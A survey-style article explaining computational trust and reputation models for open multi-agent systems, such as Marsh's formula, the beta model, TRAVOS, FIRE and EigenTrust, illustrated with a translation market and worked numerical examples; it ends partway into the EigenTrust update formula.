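# Trust and reputation as decentralized social control in open agent systems

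## What are trust, reputation and social control in an open agent system?

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, and pursues the goal it is given without asking for instructions at every step. When many agents trade, negotiate or share work, they form a multi-agent system. The system is open if agents made by different parties can enter and leave freely, and if nobody can inspect or guarantee how they work inside. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, characterises open systems as having decentralised control and components that run at the same time and cannot access each other's internal state.

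That last feature causes most of the trouble. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) point out in *Trust in multi-agent systems* that the agents in an open system probably represent different stakeholders, so the most plausible way to design each agent is to have it maximise its own utility. An agent can sometimes do that by cheating.

Trust and reputation models are one family of answers. Each agent keeps a record of how others behaved, shares it, and stays away from those who cheat. Discipline of this kind, which participants exert on one another by watching, reporting, avoiding and excluding, goes by the name of social control. It needs no central enforcer. (Researchers in this field write of agents that believe, promise and lie. For a program this is shorthand: a belief is a stored value that affects what the program does next, and a lie is a message that contradicts it.)

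In a market where agents buy and sell translations, a buyer agent for a firm that exports pumps might need a manual translated from Portuguese into Finnish. Several dozen seller agents offer to do the job at similar prices, and the buyer must pay in advance. Most sellers deliver a usable translation, but some take the money and return a text of about the right length that resembles Finnish and garbles the safety warnings. Nobody at the firm reads Finnish, so the firm may not find out until a customer complains.

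### Hard and soft security

Suppose this market has good conventional security. Every agent logs in with a password, signs its messages cryptographically and can open only the files that concern it. The bad seller passes all these checks. It has a valid account, it sent the file itself, and nobody altered the file on the way.

*Trust Management in Online Communities* (Jøsang, 2010) explains why. Traditional information security assumes an owner who wants to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a resource and sets a policy on who may use it. On an open network, the user is often the one harmed, because a resource that somebody else owns turns out to be deceptive. Passwords and signatures don't help the pump firm's agent decide which sellers to avoid, which matters more to it than keeping the seller out of its files.

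Lars Rasmusson and Sverker Janson distinguished "hard" from "soft" security in a 1996 paper on Internet commerce. Hard security, such as a password, keeps intruders out, but anyone who gets past it can reach everything behind it. Soft security assumes that some bad participants are already inside and helps the rest avoid dealing with them. Rasmusson and Janson made the participants, rather than an outside authority, responsible for soft security, and called this social control.

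Soft security also has a vaguer definition of an offender than hard security, where an offender is anyone who breaks a written policy. A sloppy translation, for example, may break no law or market rule, and two buyers may disagree about whether it was sloppy.

Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist, made a more general case in *Engineering Social Order* (2000). He said computer scientists tended to look for order among agents in rigid rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices. He wanted to keep all of these, but expected decentralised social control, in which agents monitor and sanction one another, to be one of the most effective approaches. A sanction here is any consequence of breaking a shared rule, even one as mild as a bad report.

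### A platform that checks every move

The main rival to this idea in the same research community is the electronic institution, a software counterpart of an organisation with house rules. D'Inverno and colleagues model it on the Spanish fish market, where an auction house decides who may trade, how sellers present and deliver the fish, how participants may behave, and whether they have honoured their commitments.

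Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built *AMELI*, a platform that runs such institutions. Agents never interact directly. Each one sends messages only to its "governor", a program that belongs to the platform. The governor forwards each message to the manager of the current activity, such as an auction round, and the manager checks it against the activity's rules and what has happened so far. The platform delivers valid messages to their addressees and blocks invalid ones, notifying the sender of the failure. In the demonstration, the platform refused a buyer's bid for zero units at 18 euros. The governor also keeps a list of obligations. If a buyer accepts an offer, the duty to pay stays on the list until the buyer has paid.

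A platform like this would catch many problems in the translation market. It could refuse a delivery with no file attached, or keep a seller's obligation open until something arrives. Bad translations are harder to catch. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, distinguish security, institutional and social approaches. They argue that an institution can check which actions its rules allow, forbid or require, but not how good the dealings were, partly because "good" depends on what each agent wants at the time. A rough draft is enough for a buyer who wants the gist of a letter, but it is dangerous for a pump manual.

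This argument holds only up to a point. The platform could run an automatic quality test on every translation, which would make some part of quality a rule like any other. But somebody would have to write a test that suits all the buyers, and everyone would have to accept the operator who runs it. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir treat the three approaches as complementary, which seems right because agents can also judge one another by an institution's norms, the rules they share.

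### Trust and trust scores

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as an agent's belief that another party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate, when that party could gain more by defecting. A buyer therefore has no need to trust a seller that could gain nothing by sending rubbish.

The word "trust" can mean either believing that somebody is reliable or deciding to rely on them. Jøsang calls the first evaluation trust and the second decision trust, and illustrates the difference with a rope. In a fire drill, the organisers ask people to climb down from a third-floor window on an old rope that seems to be falling apart. A sensible person refuses. If the house were actually on fire and there were no other way out, the same person would use the rope. Their opinion of it would be the same, but refusing would now be more dangerous than climbing.

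A trust score is an evaluation, one agent's own numerical estimate of how likely another agent is to do what it promised. It applies only to a particular kind of task, since a seller who handles contracts well may be bad at poetry. Some models stop at this estimate. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir would not call them trust models, because in their view trust implies a decision. In their example of what such models leave out, one agent has a trust value of 0.6 with a reliability of 1, meaning that the evidence fully supports the figure, and another has 0.8 with a reliability of 0.4. These numbers alone don't determine which agent is the better partner. The buyer might prefer the first seller for the pump manual, but might as well try the second for a lunch menu.

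### Image and reputation

A buyer that has never dealt with a seller can ask other agents about it. A witness report is one agent's statement to others about how a third agent behaved. Reputation is, broadly, what a population reports or believes about an agent, rather than what one agent knows first-hand.

Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci thought this too coarse. Their 2002 book, *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, distinguishes image from reputation, and *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) turned the distinction into a working software module. An image is an agent's own belief that a target is good or bad by some standard. A reputation is an agent's belief that a certain evaluation of the target is circulating, whether or not that evaluation is true.

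An image becomes a reputation in stages. Suppose buyer A thinks that seller S is careless. That is A's image of S. If A also knows that buyers B, C and D each think S careless, A knows of a shared evaluation, which is still a kind of image and has identifiable holders. At the next stage, A believes that B, C and D would each confirm, if asked, that there is talk of S being careless. Sabater and colleagues call this a shared voice. At the last stage, A knows only that there is talk in the market of S being careless, and cannot identify the agents who would confirm it. S then has a reputation in the full sense.

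So A can accept that S has a bad reputation and still think well of S. A can also pass the reputation on, because in doing so A vouches only that the rumour exists. Sabater and colleagues point out that an agent that wants to ruin a competitor does best to present the slander as hearsay, perhaps even while claiming not to believe it. A reputation can therefore spread through a population even if most members think it undeserved.

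Letting agents repeat things they do not believe looks better than the alternatives. If agents pass on only what they believe, too little information circulates. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, cite a 2008 simulation by Pinyol and colleagues in which social knowledge soon stopped circulating under that restriction. If agents instead believe whatever they hear, they no longer judge for themselves. Keeping image and reputation separate lets an agent listen to and relay information without giving up its own opinion. The drawback is that no agent is accountable for the content of a rumour. Whether the benefits outweigh this drawback presumably depends on how many agents lie, and a simulation of how far information travels does not settle that question.

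Many working systems ignore the distinction. On eBay, buyers and sellers send their ratings to a central authority, which computes a score. Giardini and colleagues call the result "centralized image" because the participants don't exchange ratings directly. Researchers also disagree about where trust models end and reputation models begin. The broad sense of reputation, which covers both what agents believe about another agent and what they merely repeat, fits most of the literature.

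### The control loop

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) describe a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour. That is the middle of the process. With the conduct itself at one end and the next buyer's decision at the other, it becomes a loop of five steps:

1. **Act.** A seller accepts an order and delivers something.
2. **Observe.** The buyer compares the delivery with the promise and records the result.
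3. **Report.** The buyer tells other buyers, or posts its verdict on a shared record.
4. **Combine.** Another buyer, about to place an order, merges the reports it has received with any experience of its own into a trust score.
5. **Choose or exclude.** That buyer orders from the seller or goes elsewhere. If enough buyers go elsewhere, the seller is out of the market, although nobody expelled it.

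A seller that can foresee the fifth step has a reason to behave at the first.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir summarise a similar cycle that Balke and colleagues proposed in 2009. It runs from one transaction to the next, with stages for recording, rating, storing and recalling behaviour and then adapting to it. Balke and colleagues could not classify existing models by the last stage because the models offered no clear strategies for using the scores. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir agree only in part, since some models do specify the decision. The gap still matters because any control takes place in the last stage.

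Each step also makes an assumption. The first assumes that agents have lasting identities to which a record of bad conduct can be attached. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as it has its money, and rejoins under a new identity, which is usually called whitewashing. One party can also hold many identities at once and pose as many separate agents, which is called a Sybil attack.

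Observation works only when conduct is visible. The pump firm cannot read what it bought, and in the weeks before a Finnish customer complains, the seller can fill many more orders while its record is still clean.

The third and fourth steps depend on agents making reports and making them honestly. Giardini and colleagues note that many people do not leave feedback, and that those who do lean towards praise. Sabater and colleagues suggest that the markedly positive ratings on eBay reflect a "courtesy equilibrium", in which users rate one another kindly and the ratings lose some of their deterrent effect. Such reports can mislead even if no one is malicious, because a buyer that combines twenty polite ones gets a high score but learns very little from it.

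The fifth step requires alternative partners, because a low trust score keeps a seller from getting the order only if the buyer can find a better seller. If only one seller translates Portuguese to Finnish, the buyer is in the position of the person in Jøsang's burning house and may place the order even though it knows the seller's record is poor.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. If the reports are worthless, two agents that deal with each other often can still rely on their own experience, though the loop then includes only the two of them. If names do not last, they cannot do even that, because the buyer cannot tell whether it has met this seller before. In a large open market, the same two agents may well never meet twice, so a buyer will often have only strangers' reports to go on.

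## How does an agent turn its own experience into a trust score?

A buyer that has dealt with a seller before can start from its own records. A usable score has to reflect both the share of orders that went well and the number of orders the buyer has placed. If the score were only the share, a seller with one good delivery from one order would score 100 per cent and rank above a seller with 98 good deliveries out of 100.

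### Marsh's formula

The first well-known computational model of trust, presented in Marsh's (1994) *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, distinguished three quantities instead of counting deliveries. Basic trust is an agent's general readiness to trust, formed by all its past experience. General trust is how much it trusts a particular partner, and situational trust is how much it trusts that partner with a particular task. For example, Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. All three quantities range from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, and an agent that trusts blindly no longer considers the evidence.

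To decide on an order, the agent computes

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, from −1 to +1, and importance is how much the matter counts for it, from 0 to 1. The estimate of general trust comes from memory. A "realist" agent averages its past trust in the partner over similar situations, an optimist takes the highest value it remembers, and a pessimist takes the lowest. The agent goes ahead if situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold:

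threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust)

Suppose the pump firm's buyer puts the utility of a translated manual at 0.8, its importance at 0.9, the risk at 0.5 and the seller's competence at 0.8. If the buyer's general trust in the seller is 0.7, situational trust is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.30, so the buyer places the order. If general trust is only 0.2, situational trust drops to 0.14 and the threshold rises to 0.45, so the buyer refuses.

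Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, the formula can produce high situational trust when a seller the buyer thoroughly distrusts offers a job that would harm the buyer. Marsh called the resulting behaviour Machiavellian. Marsh's later textbook chapter on the model, eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, avoids the problem by assuming that utility is positive. The importance term in the formula multiplies both sides of the comparison, so if it is above zero it cancels out and cannot change the decision, unless importance also affects the estimates of risk or competence.

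A more serious problem is that a general trust of 0.7 has no clear meaning. In the textbook chapter, trust rises after a good experience and falls after a bad one. The designer chooses the size of the change, which depends on how important the situation was. Two buyers with identical records could therefore hold values of 0.3 and 0.8, and nobody could tell from later deliveries which was right. Marsh defends the model for its simplicity, arguing that people should be able to understand the mathematics of a system that helps them decide whom to trust.

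### Counting good and bad outcomes

In the beta model, a trust score is an estimate of the probability that the next outcome will be good. Ismail and Jøsang used the model in 2002 for a central rating system. *A Trust and Reputation Model for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations* (Patel, 2007) built it into TRAVOS, which each agent runs for itself. In TRAVOS, an outcome is good if the partner did everything the contract required and bad otherwise.

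The calculation starts from the assumption that a seller has some fixed reliability p, which the buyer does not know. Before the first order, the buyer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A seller with reliability p produces a particular sequence of r good and s bad outcomes with probability pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the values of p that make the observed record more probable become more likely themselves, in exactly that proportion. The result is a curve over all possible values of p, called a beta distribution, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its mean is the trust score:

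score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no experience, the score is 0.50. Patel follows a buyer that sees a failure, a success and then three more failures. Its score for the seller falls to 0.33, returns to 0.50, and then drops to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.29. Each new outcome moves the score less as the record grows. Of the two sellers from the start of this section, the formula sensibly ranks the one with 98 good deliveries out of 100 (0.97) above the one with a single good delivery out of one (0.67).

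Because the score is a prediction, an experimenter can check it against a provider's true reliability. Patel simulated 101 service providers whose true reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and measured the average gap between an agent's scores and the true values. An agent that always answered 0.5 would be off by about 0.25 on average. For agents that used only their own experience, the gap shrank as the number of interactions with each provider rose from zero to twenty. This test favors the model because the simulated providers behaved just as it assumes, each with a fixed probability of success. Real sellers may do better work for large customers or get worse over time.

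The model also reduces each delivery to good or bad. Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* extends it to ratings with several levels by replacing the beta distribution with its generalisation, the Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability for each level. In his example, one agent receives ten ratings of "average", and another five of the lowest rating and five of the highest. As a single number, both score 0.5. A buyer that needs a safe pump manual would much prefer the consistently average seller, but can see the difference only if it keeps a separate count for each level.

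### Confidence

Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give a score of 0.75, and 80 good and 20 bad give 0.79. The second score is more certain because it is based on ten times as many outcomes. The standard deviation of the beta distribution, which measures how widely the plausible values of p are spread, is about 0.12 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

TRAVOS therefore computes a separate confidence value, the probability that the seller's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the score. In Patel's worked example, an agent choosing a provider of web content uses a margin of 0.2 and requires a confidence of at least 0.95. One candidate has three successes and no failures, which gives a score of 0.80 but a confidence of only 0.87. Another has 18 successes and 11 failures, which gives a score of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.98. The first candidate has the higher score, but its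 confidence value is too low, so the agent asks other agents about that candidate before choosing.

A designer could instead combine the two numbers into one, for example by lowering the score when there is little evidence. But a low score could then mean either a bad seller or an unfamiliar one, and only the unfamiliar one may be worth a small trial order.

Subjective logic, Jøsang's system for reasoning with uncertain opinions, keeps them apart in another way. An opinion about a seller consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the score the seller would get if there were no evidence at all. The score is belief plus base rate times uncertainty. Every opinion corresponds to a beta distribution. With the usual settings, belief is r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief is s ÷ (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the remainder, 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). With a base rate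 of 0.5 the score is the same as in the beta model:

| Good / bad outcomes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score | TRAVOS confidence (margin 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 / 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 18 / 11 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 | above 0.99 |

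Uncertainty depends only on the number of outcomes, while the TRAVOS confidence measure also depends on the mix of successes and failures. An unbroken run of successes reaches a confidence of 0.95 after eight orders, whereas an evenly mixed record needs about 22. Even a buyer with no experience has a confidence of 0.40, because a margin of 0.2 on either side of 0.5 covers two fifths of the scale. Uncertainty is easier to interpret when a buyer is deciding whether it has seen enough of a seller, but confidence is more useful when it needs to know how far off its score might be.

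The base rate also lets the buyer use what it knows about the market. Jøsang suggests setting it to the community's average score, so that newcomers to a market full of cheats start with low scores. With a base rate of 0.2, the score of the seller with three successes drops from 0.80 to 0.68, while the score of the seller with 80 successes and 20 failures barely changes.

### Forgetting

If an agent simply totals good and bad outcomes, a delivery from three years ago counts as much as yesterday's. This is a problem if sellers change, for instance because an operator has installed worse translation software. Jøsang therefore multiplies the old totals by a "longevity factor" between 0 and 1 before adding new outcomes. At 1, old outcomes keep their full weight, and at 0, only the latest outcomes count.

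Jøsang applies the factor once per time period, but an agent can also apply it at every order. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 10, however long the record is. A seller with a long perfect record has a score of 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92. One failure changes the weighted totals to 9 good and 1 bad, and the score falls to 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. Without forgetting, one failure after 100 successes leaves the score at 0.98.

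The table compares several factors. Its last column shows the standard deviation of the score for a seller whose reliability stays at 0.8.

| Factor per order | Score after a long perfect record | After one failure | Failures in a row until the score is below 0.5 | Fluctuation for a steady seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 69 | 0.03 |
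| 1 (no forgetting, 100 orders) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 101 | 0.04, and shrinking with each order |

A buyer with a forgetting factor of 0.9 notices a seller's collapse after seven bad orders, while a buyer that forgets nothing needs 101. But forgetting also makes the score noisier. With a factor of 0.9, a steady seller's score often moves by 0.08 in either direction through luck alone, so the buyer may drop a good seller after a short unlucky run. No factor avoids both slow detection and noise. The best choice depends on how often sellers change, which the buyer usually doesn't know. Some sellers also deliberately exploit a score that reacts slowly.

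Forgetting also limits confidence. If the totals never add up to more than 10, uncertainty never falls below 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. A seller that fails one time in five will typically have totals of about 8 successes and 2 failures, which give a confidence of 0.92. A buyer that combined this forgetting factor with Patel's requirement of 0.95 would rarely be satisfied with such a seller's record, even after a thousand orders. The agent's designer therefore has to set the forgetting factor and the required confidence together.

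The score also depends on whether the factor applies per order or per period. With a factor per order, a seller that has been inactive for a year keeps its old score. With a factor per period, its record fades and its score drifts back to the base rate. For example, with a factor of 0.9, ten idle periods would lower the score of a seller with ten successes from 0.92 to 0.82. This seems reasonable if sellers change even when the buyer isn't observing them, but it penalises reliable sellers of rarely needed services.

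### Trust as a set of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone objected to treating trust as a probability. As Patel summarises their papers of 1998 and 2001, they argued that a probability captures only how predictable a partner is and leaves out its competence and attitudes. They define trust as a state of mind that leads an agent to delegate part of its plan to another. To trust a seller in this sense, a buyer must believe that the seller can do the job (competence), that the seller intends to do it (willingness), and that the buyer needs to hand the job over (dependence). Other beliefs concern whether the seller will persist until the job is done and whether it is confident of its own ability. They also separate the partner's qualities from external conditions, such as obstacles that neither side controls.

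A frequency computed from a seller's past deliveries cannot show how much the buyer depends on the seller, because dependence is a fact about the buyer's situation. In a passage that Jøsang quotes, Castelfranchi and Falcone also write that a possible loss may seem "an intolerable risk" however unlikely it is and however large the gain. That objection applies to decision trust rather than to the score, since a buyer can use the beta model and still refuse any order that could ruin the buyer.

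Their cognitive theory is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose two sellers each have six good deliveries and four bad ones, so that both score 0.58. The first failed on four legal contracts because its software lacks the vocabulary. The second did small jobs properly but kept the money for four large ones without doing the work. The buyer stops believing that the first seller is competent at contracts and that the second is willing to do what it is paid for. It can still send manuals to the first seller, but it should pay the second only on delivery, if it deals with that seller at all. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir say more generally that in cognitive models the intermediate steps can matter as much as the final value.

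With the beta model, the buyer could keep separate counts for contracts and manuals, and for small and large orders. This works if there are enough orders. Ten orders spread over five categories leave two in each, and two successes out of two give a score of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19, which leaves the score quite uncertain. The counts would also show only that large orders fail, so the buyer would still have to work out that the seller was stealing rather than overworked.

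The cognitive theory needs somebody to supply the beliefs, which is its weakness. Patel considers most of them very hard to implement, because the buyer needs a model of the seller's goals and reasoning. Ramchurn and colleagues observe that theories of this kind assume an agent knows other agents' motivations. When Pinyol and Sabater-Mir compare the information that different models use, they list direct interaction for Marsh's model and nothing for Castelfranchi and Falcone's. Its dependence on supplied beliefs also makes the theory difficult to test. If a trusted seller fails, the buyer can blame a wrong belief about competence, willingness, persistence or outside obstacles, and the theory does not determine which. By contrast, if a hundred similar sellers each have a beta score of 0.9 and thirty of them fail on the next order, the scores are wrong.

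For routine purchases, where outcomes are frequent and easy to classify, counting therefore looks like the better starting point. It is less useful with strangers. A buyer that has never dealt with a seller gets only the base rate from the beta model, and Marsh's agents fall back on their basic trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone's buyer can reason from other evidence. A good sample translation supports a belief in competence, and a deposit that the seller would lose by cheating supports a belief in willingness. In an open system, though, the buyer cannot inspect the seller's internal state to check these inferences, and a seller that plans to take the money and leave has an incentive to appear willing.

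## How does an agent use what other agents report?

In a large market, a buyer learns slowly from its own orders because it has never dealt with most of the sellers it considers, though some other buyer usually has. In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) simulated 100 sellers of varying quality serving 500 buyers. Buyers that relied only on their own experience needed more than 100 orders to do reasonably well. Even then, they earned less per order than buyers that also read other customers' references did after five orders.

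Another buyer's report may be wrong. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006) describes an agent that is shopping for a car and asks its owner's friends' agents to rate the local dealers. One of these agents earns a commission from a dealer, so it has a reason to praise that dealer. An honest report can also mislead. For example, a regular customer may get better service than a newcomer would, and what one buyer calls excellent another may call satisfactory. The buyer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each report.

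### Four kinds of evidence

FIRE, the model that Huynh and colleagues built, runs separately inside each agent and draws on four sources:

- the agent's own past dealings with the seller
- rules about roles, such as "expect complete honesty from an agent with the same owner"
- witness reports, which the agent has to go and find
- references, which the seller collects from past customers and presents itself

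A buyer finds witnesses by asking two of its acquaintances about the seller. An acquaintance that has dealt with the seller returns its ratings, and one that hasn't names two other agents to ask. The search stops when the buyer has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals is five links long. This method assumes that agents will answer without payment, although some other designs pay for honest reports.

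A buyer does not have to search for references, because the seller provides them. After each job, the seller asks the customer for a digitally signed rating, which the seller cannot alter, and keeps the best ratings to show to future buyers. A buyer should therefore expect references to make the seller look better than it is.

All ratings run from −1 to +1. For each source, FIRE computes a weighted average in which recent ratings count for more. A rating that is t rounds old has the weight e^(−t/λ), and Huynh and colleagues chose λ so that a five-round-old rating counts half as much as a new one. (For rules, the weight is the strength of the agent's belief in the rule.)

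Each average also gets a reliability between 0 and 1. With the default settings, this is 1 − 0.5ʷ multiplied by a factor that falls as the ratings disagree, where w is the sum of the weights. One fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and three identical fresh ratings give 0.875. FIRE then averages the four sources, weighting each by its reliability times a fixed coefficient. The coefficient is 2 for own experience and for rules, 1 for witness reports and 0.5 for references.

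Suppose the pump firm's buyer has placed one order with a seller and given it a mediocre rating of 0.2. Three witnesses rate the seller 0.8, and the seller presents five perfect references. If all the ratings are fresh and no rules apply, the weights are 1.00 for the buyer's own experience, 0.88 for the witnesses and 0.48 for the references, and the overall score is 0.59. After many more orders rated 0.2, the score would still be about 0.47. With these coefficients, other agents' opinions can carry up to 43 per cent of the weight (1.5 ÷ 3.5), no matter how well the buyer knows the seller. TRAVOS avoids this by consulting witnesses only when the buyer has too little experience with the seller.

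### How FIRE performed

Huynh and colleagues used a simulated market to compare buyers that used FIRE with buyers that chose sellers at random and buyers that used SPORAS, an earlier system in which a central server keeps one score for each seller. The market had 10 good sellers, 40 ordinary ones, 45 bad ones and 5 erratic ones. Each order earned the buyer between −10 and +10. Agents were placed at random on a sphere, and buyers outside a seller's normal range got worse service the farther away they were. Every agent reported honestly, and Huynh and colleagues did not test the role rules.

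The table shows the average gain per order. The last two rows come from a separate run that measured what references add.

| Buyer's method | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| FIRE without references | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| FIRE, same run | 0.71 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

SPORAS was slightly ahead on the first order, but this probably means little, because FIRE's figure for that order differed by almost 0.9 between the two runs. FIRE did better from the second order on, although it had much less information. After ten rounds, FIRE used an average of 3.3 ratings per evaluation, and SPORAS used 15.6.

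Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to the weight FIRE gives to the buyer's own experience. A SPORAS score combines ratings from buyers all over the sphere, many of them much closer to the seller or much farther from it than the buyer using the score. FIRE's lead therefore depends partly on the assumption that a seller serves different buyers differently. When agents came and went, moved around and changed in quality all at once, buyers using FIRE still earned between 4 and 5 per order, while those using SPORAS did no better than buyers choosing at random.

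The references helped a great deal even though sellers picked their best ones, because nobody in this market lied and a bad seller had few good references to pick from. Using references in place of witness reports also cut a run's computing time to about a fifteenth.

### Checking reports against later deliveries

An agent can learn which witnesses to believe by comparing what they reported with what it later experienced. Huynh added such a check to FIRE. After each order, the buyer computes the difference between its own rating of the seller and each report it had received about that seller. The witness gets a credibility rating of 1 minus the difference if the difference is less than 0.5, and −1 otherwise. The buyer averages these ratings, with recent ones again counting for more, and multiplies the weight of the witness's future reports by the result. It ignores witnesses whose average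 is zero or less, and gives new witnesses a credibility of 0.5.

This measures how useful a witness is to a particular buyer, not how honest the witness is. A privileged customer who truthfully praises a seller would rightly lose credibility with ordinary customers. But a seller whose quality varies a lot can make an honest witness seem dishonest. Huynh chose the threshold of 0.5 because honest ratings in the simulation never varied by more than that, and proposed a way for agents to adjust the threshold to the variation they observe.

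In one test, every witness exaggerated how good the sellers were. Buyers using FIRE did well at first, because the reports inflated all the sellers' ratings and the good sellers still ranked highest. After a few orders, the buyers knew how good these sellers were, and the inflated ratings of the remaining sellers looked better. The buyers tried those sellers and earned less. They then learned to ignore the witnesses, and their earnings recovered. Buyers using SPORAS, which has no check on witnesses, did not recover.

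Huynh also tested references from colluding customers, each with up to four favourite sellers. FIRE beat SPORAS in every test but one, in which all the customers praised their favourites extravagantly and disparaged everyone else. When fewer than half of the witnesses or customers were inaccurate, FIRE did about as well as in an honest market. It was worse at catching modest than gross exaggeration, which suggests that a careful liar would stay just below the threshold.

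### How TRAVOS shrinks a report

A TRAVOS witness reports how many good and bad outcomes it has had with a seller. The simplest way to combine these reports is to add up the counts and apply the beta model, as if the buyer had seen all the outcomes itself. Patel shows how easily a liar can exploit this. In the example, three honest witnesses report 7 good and 2 bad outcomes, 4 good and 2 bad, and 6 good and 1 bad, which gives a score of 0.75. If the third witness is a competitor of the seller and instead reports 4 good and 75 bad outcomes, the score drops to 0.17. Worse, the confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.99, because the many invented outcomes are counted as evidence.

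TRAVOS therefore adjusts each report before adding it:

1. The buyer works out the score that the report implies and notes which of five equal ranges it falls into, such as 0.6 to 0.8.
2. It looks up the witness's earlier reports in the same range, about any seller, and counts how often its own order from the seller in question then went well.
3. It turns these counts into a beta distribution and computes how much of the curve lies inside the range. This share, ρ, is the estimated probability that the report is accurate.
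4. It moves the mean and variance of the report's own beta distribution towards those of an empty record, so that only the fraction ρ of the difference remains, and converts the result back into counts.

If a witness keeps giving sellers scores of around 0.7, and about 70 per cent of the buyer's orders from those sellers go well, the curve peaks inside the range and ρ is high. For a witness with no history, ρ is 0.2, because each range covers a fifth of the scale. As a result, 79 mostly invented outcomes from a new witness count for about 0.6 of an outcome.

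Applying Patel's formulas to the same reports gives the scores below. In the last row, the buyer has ten earlier reports in the relevant range from each witness. After each honest witness's reports, 7 of the 10 orders went well. The liar had warned the buyer about ten sellers, and 8 of them delivered properly.

| How the buyer treats the reports | All three honest | Third witness lies |
|---|---|---|
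| Adds them up as they are | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Adjusts them, no history with the witnesses | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Adjusts them, ten earlier reports from each | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The adjustment removes most of the damage, but it also discards much of the accurate information. Even after ten accurate reports, ρ is only 0.54, and a report of nine outcomes counts for about two. This seems acceptable when lies are common, but in a mostly honest market, a buyer would lose a lot of good information.

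A common alternative is to discard reports that differ too much from the majority. Patel objects that this fails when at least half of the witnesses are inaccurate, and that it ignores which witnesses were wrong before. Patel compared TRAVOS with the beta reputation system, the central rating system from the previous section, and found that the TRAVOS models significantly outperformed similar models.

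Both FIRE and TRAVOS can check a report only if the buyer goes on to deal with the seller. This probably makes false warnings harder to detect than false praise. A buyer that believes false praise places an order and finds out, but one that believes a false warning goes elsewhere and may never learn it was false.

### Using social ties

The buyer could also ask why a witness might lie. REGRET, which Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra presented in 2001, relies on a social network, a graph of the relationships between agents. An agent uses the graph to find witnesses, choose which to consult and weight their reports. REGRET can also judge a stranger by the reputation of its neighbours in the graph, or give it a default score based on its role, such as buyer or seller.

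Huynh and colleagues adopted only REGRET's method of rating direct experience, with a different formula for recency. They object that REGRET does not specify how an agent would get the graph of relationships between agents. In an open system, few agents will publish who pays them commissions.

TRAVOS-R, an extension of TRAVOS, tries to learn the relationships instead. An agent watches how a witness and a seller behave towards each other, estimates whether they compete, cooperate or depend on each other, and corrects the witness's reports accordingly. In Patel's simulations, plain TRAVOS overtook TRAVOS-R as buyers gained more experience of the witnesses' reports, but when most witnesses were biased, TRAVOS-R stayed ahead regardless of the buyers' experience. Knowledge of social ties therefore seems most useful when buyers have little experience of the witnesses or when most witnesses are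 biased.

### EigenTrust

In the designs so far, each buyer computes its own score for a seller. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) instead gave each agent a single score that holds for everybody. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another and malicious peers distribute fake files.

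Each peer starts by rating the peers it has downloaded from. For each one, it subtracts the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that its ratings add up to 1. Suppose peer A has had 12 good and 2 bad downloads from B, 10 good ones from C, and 3 bad ones from D. The differences are 10, 10 and −3, so A's ratings are 0.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D.

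Because every peer has only one unit of trust to distribute, a liar gains nothing by claiming a thousand good downloads. But normalising also makes D look just like a peer that A has never met, and it hides whether B and C, each rated 0.5, are excellent or merely the best A has found.

EigenTrust then weights each peer's ratings by that peer's own score. The reasoning is that peers who provide honest files will probably report honestly too. This looks circular, since the scores depend on one another, but a computer can start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the scores stop changing:

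new t = (1 − a)C′t + a·p

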